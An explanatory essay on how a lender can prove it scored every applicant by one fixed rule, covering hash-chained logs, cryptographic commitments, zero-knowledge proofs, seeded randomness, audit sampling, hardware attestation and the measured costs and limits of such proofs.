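A lender that wants to keep its scoring model and its customers' data private still has to convince outsiders that it scored everyone by the same rule. Kroll and colleagues propose doing this with cryptography, which engineers have to build into the system from the start.

The goal of these records and proofs is procedural regularity, which requires four things. The firm used the same rule for every decision. It fixed and recorded that rule before it knew who would apply. Anyone who has the rule and the inputs can reproduce the decision. If the decision involves chance, nobody with a stake in the result can influence the draw.

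### Why publishing the code is neither necessary nor sufficient

Published code doesn't show which program a lender ran. An employee could score some applications with last year's version, and the code on the website would look the same. If the lender updates its model often, the published version may also be out of date by the time anyone has studied it.

A tester learns only how the program treats the inputs she tries, and a dishonest developer can write software that behaves well during tests and differently in use, as Volkswagen did to defeat emissions tests. Rice's theorem also shows that no automatic method can determine, for every possible program, whether its behavior has a given property. This limit matters more for complicated software than for a short scorecard, which is easy to analyze.

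The lender also doesn't need to publish its code. An outsider only needs evidence that ties each decision to one fixed rule, and the lender can supply this without revealing the rule. To do so, the lender needs a reliable log, a commitment to the rule and, for checkers who aren't allowed to see the rule or the data, a proof for each decision.

### A log that the firm can't quietly rewrite

The log has to cover more than the model. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, borrow their approach from English administrative law, under which courts mostly examine how an official reached a decision, not whether it was right. They divide the process into four stages and ask what a reviewer would need from each:

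- commissioning: why the firm wanted the system, what risks it foresaw and what it bought from suppliers
- model building: where the data came from, how developers filled in missing values, and which approaches they tried and dropped
- decision-making: the inputs and outputs, the version of the system, what the staff saw and did, and what happened afterward
- investigation: who audited the system, what they found and what the firm disclosed

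Cobbe and colleagues insist on recording what happens in practice, because it often differs from the written procedure. For a loan, the record would include the application as received, the credit report, the score, the cut-off and anything the loan officer changed. Timestamps would show whether the officer recorded her own view before she saw the score.

They also warn against recording everything. A huge log is expensive to store, puts people's privacy at risk and can make it hard for a reviewer to find the relevant facts.

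An ordinary log is a weak form of evidence because the firm can edit it like any other file. A common remedy uses a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short value that changes unpredictably if anyone alters the file. The lender calculates a value for each entry from the entry itself and the value before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, recordᵢ)

Every evening, the lender publishes the latest hash in its chain of records or sends it to the regulator. If someone changes entry 4,000 a month later, the hash for that entry and every hash after it change, so the chain no longer matches what the lender published or sent. Each SHA-256 hash is only 32 bytes, and the records stay private.

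The chain can't detect a lie that was in the entry from the start. The lender can also edit the day's entries until it publishes the evening value, so publishing every few minutes would be safer.

### A commitment to the rule

Before it accepts applications, the lender also publishes a commitment to its rule. Kroll and colleagues compare this to a sealed envelope whose contents outsiders can't read and the lender can't change. When the lender later reveals the rule and a secret number called the opening key, anyone can check that they match the commitment.

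The key is essential for short rules. Suppose a lender uses the earlier example,

score = 500 + 2 × income − 4 × debt

with income and debt in thousands of dollars and a cut-off of 600. If competitors knew the form of the rule, the cut-off and that both weights were whole numbers between −10 and 10, and the starting value were between 0 and 999, there would be only 441,000 possible rules. A laptop could hash them all within seconds and see which one matched. Mixing in a long random key makes this search hopeless.

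A regulator who is legally allowed to see the model and the applications may need only a log and a commitment. The lender can give her the model, the applications and the opening key, and her computer can recalculate all 10,000 scores almost instantly, without advanced cryptography.

The lender could refuse to open the commitment, or claim to have lost the key. Kroll and colleagues suggest that an authority could then punish the lender and assume the worst about the missing rule, as courts sometimes do when a party destroys evidence. This works only if someone has the power to demand the key, and applicants and journalists usually don't.

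### A proof for each decision

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is that the committed rule, applied to this applicant's data, gives this decision.

The small scoring rule shows how this is possible. One well-known kind of commitment hides a number m by calculating

Com(m, k) = gᵐ × hᵏ (mod p)

where g, h and p are public numbers and k is the secret key. "Mod p" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by p, a very large prime. Multiplying two such commitments gives a commitment to the sum of the hidden numbers, so people can do arithmetic on numbers they can't see.

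Suppose the lender has published separate commitments to the starting value (C₀), the two weights (C₁ and C₂) and the cut-off (Cₜ). An applicant who earns $50,000 and owes $10,000 can calculate

D = C₀ × C₁⁵⁰ × C₂¹⁰ ÷ Cₜ

D is a commitment to −40, the gap between her score and the cut-off (500 + 100 − 40 − 600). She can't see that number, but she knows D comes from the published rule and her own data because she calculated D herself.

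The lender now has to prove only that the number inside D is negative, which it does by proving that 39, one less than the shortfall, is not negative. It writes 39 in binary as 0000100111, commits to each of the ten digits separately, and proves that each is 0 or 1. The applicant can combine the ten commitments and check that they match D. If the lender had refused someone with a score of 610, it would have had to write −11 as ten binary digits, which is impossible.

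To prove that a digit is 0 or 1 without revealing which, the lender must answer a random challenge. If it had committed to any other number, it could answer correctly only by a very unlikely guess. In practice, the lender's computer usually derives the challenge by hashing the commitments, so the applicant doesn't have to supply it and can check the proof at any time.

This shortcut relies on the applicant knowing her own data. To let the public check the decision as well, the lender has to hide her data too. Kroll and colleagues use three commitments, one each to the rule, the applicant's data and the decision. A general-purpose proof system breaks the calculation into additions and multiplications and proves that the committed rule, applied to the committed data, gives the committed decision.

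| Who checks | What they have | What they can check |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant | Her data, the decision letter, and the keys to B and C | B contains her data, C contains the decision in her letter, and the proof links both to the published A |
| Anyone | A, and every applicant's B, C and proof | Every proof is valid and uses the same A |
| The regulator | All of this, plus the rule and its key on demand | Whether the rule is lawful, and whether the lender's accounts match the logged decisions |

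The applicant should check that the A in her proof matches the published one. Otherwise, the lender could commit to a harsher rule just for her and truthfully prove that it had followed that rule.

Even a perfect proof doesn't stop someone from working out the rule by sending in test applications, because the decisions themselves reveal it.

### Decisions that involve chance

Suppose the lender approves 100 borderline applicants at random to measure how often it wrongly refuses people. A manager could repeat the draw until it included his cousin. Nobody could detect this from the code, because the program could have produced any of the draws.

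An employer could exploit a language model in a similar way. If the model rejects a certain résumé in 30 percent of runs, an employer who wants a rejection can run it three times and have about a 66 percent chance of getting at least one.

Kroll and colleagues propose generating all the random choices from one recorded number, called a seed, so that a reviewer can replay them. The lender must not be able to choose the seed. The seed could combine a secret number that the lender committed to before applications opened, a number that each applicant enters on her form, and a random value that a public body publishes afterward. The lender then can't predict the seed or draw a new one without leaving evidence.

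Replaying the calculation can still give a different result, because the arithmetic in most machine-learning software rounds numbers slightly differently on different hardware, as Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues (2026) point out in *ZKBoost*. A borderline applicant could pass on one computer and fail on another. *ZKBoost* avoids this by using arithmetic with a fixed number of digits, which changed the accuracy of its models by no more than one percentage point.

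### Checking a random sample

The lender doesn't have to prove every decision. If a fraction d of its decisions departed from the rule, the chance that n random checks miss all of them is

(1 − d)ⁿ

If 1 percent of decisions departed from the stated rule, a regulator who checked 300 decisions at random would have about a 5 percent chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of missing every departure. If only 0.1 percent departed, the regulator would need to check about 3,000 decisions to keep that chance at 5 percent.

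The lender must finish and publish its log before anyone draws the sample, and someone other than the lender must draw it. If the lender knew in advance which 300 files the regulator would open, it could make sure those were in order.

Sampling saves the most money when each check is expensive. Recalculating a simple score costs almost nothing, so there is no reason to check only 300 files. But if a person has to phone an employer to confirm each applicant's income, at $50 a file, checking 300 files costs $15,000 and checking 10,000 costs $500,000.

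Checking a sample of decisions is likely to miss rare favors. If the manager broke the rule only once, to approve his cousin, a random sample of 300 out of 10,000 decisions has a 3 percent chance of including that file. Finding no departures in 300 checks is therefore good evidence that the lender doesn't routinely break its rule, but not that it never does.

Auditors can reduce the number of zero-knowledge proofs in a similar way. *FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier system called OATH, in which an auditor chooses which decisions the firm has to prove while the system is in operation. This reduced the number of proofs in a fairness test from one million to 7,600. If one decision in 1,000 departed from the rule, 7,600 random checks would miss every departure only about once in 2,000 attempts.

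### Hardware attestation

A firm can also run its model on a chip that reports what software it has loaded. The chip sets aside a protected area that the rest of the computer, including the lender's own administrators, is not supposed to be able to read or change. It hashes the program and model in that area and signs the hash with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. The software can attach hashes of the applicant's data and the decision. The applicant, or an app acting for her, checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key and compares the model's hash with the one the lender published.

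This is usually much faster than a zero-knowledge proof because the chip runs the model almost normally and only adds a signature, so it could work for language models that are too large for such proofs.

In return, the applicant has to trust that the manufacturer designed the chip well and protected its keys. The manufacturer has little interest in who gets a loan, so the bigger worry is that the lender may own the computer and can tamper with it in private. In 2018, researchers used an attack called Foreshadow to extract signing keys from Intel processors, which would have let an attacker forge these reports. Intel fixed that flaw, but others have followed. Running the model in an independent company's data center would make physical tampering harder for the lender.

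Researchers have also combined the two methods, using protected hardware to reduce the computation that zero-knowledge proofs require, according to *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of ways to govern AI systems while they run.

### Proofs about the model itself

A proof that the lender used the same model for everyone does not show how that model treats different groups. The lender can try to prove that separately, by testing the model on applicants or by analyzing its weights.

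In the first method, the lender proves the model's decisions for a set of applicants and then proves the difference in approval rates. *ZK-SR117* (2026) tests a design for proving fair-lending statistics on 409,905 real American mortgage applications from 2022. Its model is deliberately simple and uses four inputs: income, loan amount, debt-to-income ratio, and the ratio of the loan to the home's value. Such a proof applies only to the applicants in the data.

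Zhang and colleagues chose the second method to avoid depending on a particular set of applicants. They calculate an upper limit on the difference between groups from the model's weights and a few statistics about the population. For logistic regression, it is

limit = ¼ × |w · δ| + ½ × (|w| · Δ)

where w contains the weights, δ the differences between the two groups' averages, and Δ the furthest that anyone is from their own group's average. Each dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results.

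The second term tends to make the limit too high to be useful. Suppose a model gives each $1,000 of income a weight of 0.02 and each $1,000 of debt a weight of −0.04. On average, men earn $5,000 more than women and owe the same amount. Everyone's income is within $100,000 of their group's average, and everyone's debt is within $50,000. The first term is 0.025, but the second is 2. Rates can't differ by more than 1, or 100 percentage points, so a limit of 2.025 rules nothing out.

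Zhang and colleagues' results have this problem. For three models trained on German credit data, the real differences in approval rates between men and women were 0.102, 0.066 and 0.021, while the calculated limits were 11.74, 10.56 and 8.80. The limits rank the models correctly, and the researchers suggest comparing them with reference scores from public models. But a lender couldn't use them to promise that its approval rates differ by less than, say, five percentage points. For a simple loan model, the first method seems better because it gives the actual difference and already takes little computation.

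A lender can prove its model's accuracy in a similar way. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes ezDPS, a system that lets a company prove how accurate its committed model is on a public dataset without revealing the model.

Another kind of proof covers how a model was trained. A lender could commit to a model that someone had edited by hand, for example by adding a branch that refuses everyone from one town. Melissaris and colleagues, some of whom work at JPMorgan, designed a proof that a secret model came from training on a committed dataset with XGBoost, a popular public method that combines many decision trees. The proof checks the finished trees rather than repeating the training, and one check is whether each split was the best one available given the data. The hand-made branch would fail this check unless the data happened to support it,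 but a model trained on biased data would pass.

They also found that earlier systems had flaws that could let a cheating company pass. Proof systems calculate with remainders, so a number that grows too large wraps around, like the hours on a clock. A cheater could use this to make a bad split look better than a good one. Applicants who rely on such a proof therefore also rely on experts having checked the proof software.

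### What proofs cost

The table shows the measured resources needed for five kinds of proof. The researchers used different computers, so the figures are only roughly comparable. The last row comes from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), which reports a test of an existing system, zkLLM, on a language model with seven billion parameters (its adjustable numbers).

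| What the firm proves | Time to prove | Size of the proof | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 credit predictions by logistic regression (Zhang and colleagues) | 0.365 seconds | 87 MB | 0.075 seconds |
| Fairness limit for the same type of model (Zhang and colleagues) | 0.006 seconds | 1.6 MB | 0.002 seconds |
| Fairness limit for a neural network with 47 million parameters (Zhang and colleagues) | 343 seconds | 1,175 MB | 16 seconds |
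| Training of 100 trees on about 30,000 credit-card records (Melissaris and colleagues) | 22 to 38 minutes | 61 GB of messages | The checker takes part throughout |
| One run of a language model with 7 billion parameters (*Towards Verifiable AI*) | 388 seconds | 0.18 MB | 2.4 seconds |

Proving time is no longer an obstacle for an ordinary credit score. A lender could prove 10,000 decisions in a few seconds at the speed Zhang and colleagues reached on one core of a MacBook Air. An 87 MB proof is inconvenient for an applicant to download, but they chose a system that produces large proofs quickly, and other systems produce much smaller ones.

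The training proof is also practical, since a lender retrains its model only occasionally. However, only the party that exchanged those 61 GB of messages with the lender can rely on the proof, so it suits a regulator better than the public. Melissaris and colleagues say a publicly checkable version is possible but would take longer to produce.

Proofs take much longer for language models. At 388 seconds per proof, proving one run for each of 300 résumés would take more than 32 hours. *zkComposer* (2026) reports that a system called zkGPT, running on a machine with 192 cores, needed 147.7 seconds to prove a model's output of 64 tokens (words or parts of words), about 1,560 times as long as the model took to produce them.

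Proving times have fallen quickly for smaller models. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) compares two systems on an image classifier with 15 million parameters. zkCNN took 88.3 seconds per proof, while the newer zkPyTorch took 2.2 seconds. But zkPyTorch still took 150 seconds per token for a language model with eight billion parameters.

Some reported advances do not remove the main burden, which is the computation needed to produce a proof. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a framework that can reportedly support a model with 671 billion parameters while keeping proof size and checking time constant. That helps the applicant, but the company still has to produce the proof. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer of a language model separately, with proofs of about 7 KB per layer in its tests. Many computers can therefore work at once, which shortens the wait but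 does not reduce the total work.

An approach that needs less computation is to commit to all of the model's internal calculations and reveal only a small part for checking. *Towards Verifiable AI* reports that its version takes 5.8 milliseconds to make the commitment and about 12 milliseconds to check the revealed part. But the approach gives a weaker guarantee than a full proof, and it reveals some of the model's weights, which many firms want to keep secret.

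*Beyond Training* rates zero-knowledge proofs for the largest models as still needing research and development, and finds that none of the four AI vendors it studied offers them. The tests on loan data described above used past records or public datasets. They show that proofs for credit models are feasible, but not that a lender has relied on them for live applications.

### What a valid proof leaves open

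A proof shows that the lender applied its rule correctly to the data it had. If software misread an applicant's pay slip as $30,000 instead of $50,000, the lender could wrongly refuse her and still produce a valid proof. She might notice the error when she opens commitment B, so the lender should let her see all the data in it, including any from a credit bureau.

Digital signatures can help with false inputs. An employer could sign a statement of a loan applicant's income, and the proof could show that the lender used the signed figure. *A Scalable, Privacy-Preserving Decentralized Identity and Verifiable Data Sharing Framework* (2025) describes an agency that signs the applicant's credit score. She can then prove to a lender that her score is above 700 without revealing the score or her financial records. But if the agency has confused her with someone else, it will sign the wrong score.

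The proof also does not show that the rule is justified. The hospital software that predicted health costs could have come with a valid proof for every patient and still been just as biased.

A secret rule could also be written to favor one person. Kroll and colleagues note that a postal code, sex and birth month together can single someone out. A manager could add 100 points for his cousin's combination before the lender commits to the rule, and every proof would still be valid because the lender did apply that rule to everyone. To prevent this, the lender could let a regulator read the rule, or prove more about it, for example that it uses only income and debt.

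Frequent updates also weaken the guarantee. If the lender commits to a new model every night, it can prove that each applicant faced the published rule of the day, but two similar people who applied a week apart may have faced different rules. The log should at least record when and why the rule changed.

Finally, someone has to make sure that every decision goes through the system. If a bank manager gives his cousin a loan without entering it in the log, all the logged decisions will still have valid proofs. The cousin won't complain, so checks by applicants won't expose the loan. An auditor could find it by comparing the bank's payments with the log, since every loan paid out should have a matching approval.

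A refusal missing from the log is harder to find because no money changes hands. The lender could give each applicant a signed receipt with commitment B as soon as she applies, before it calculates her score. If no decision for that receipt appears in the log, she has evidence that the lender dropped her application or decided it some other way. This doesn't help people whom a branch employee talks out of applying, because they never get a receipt.
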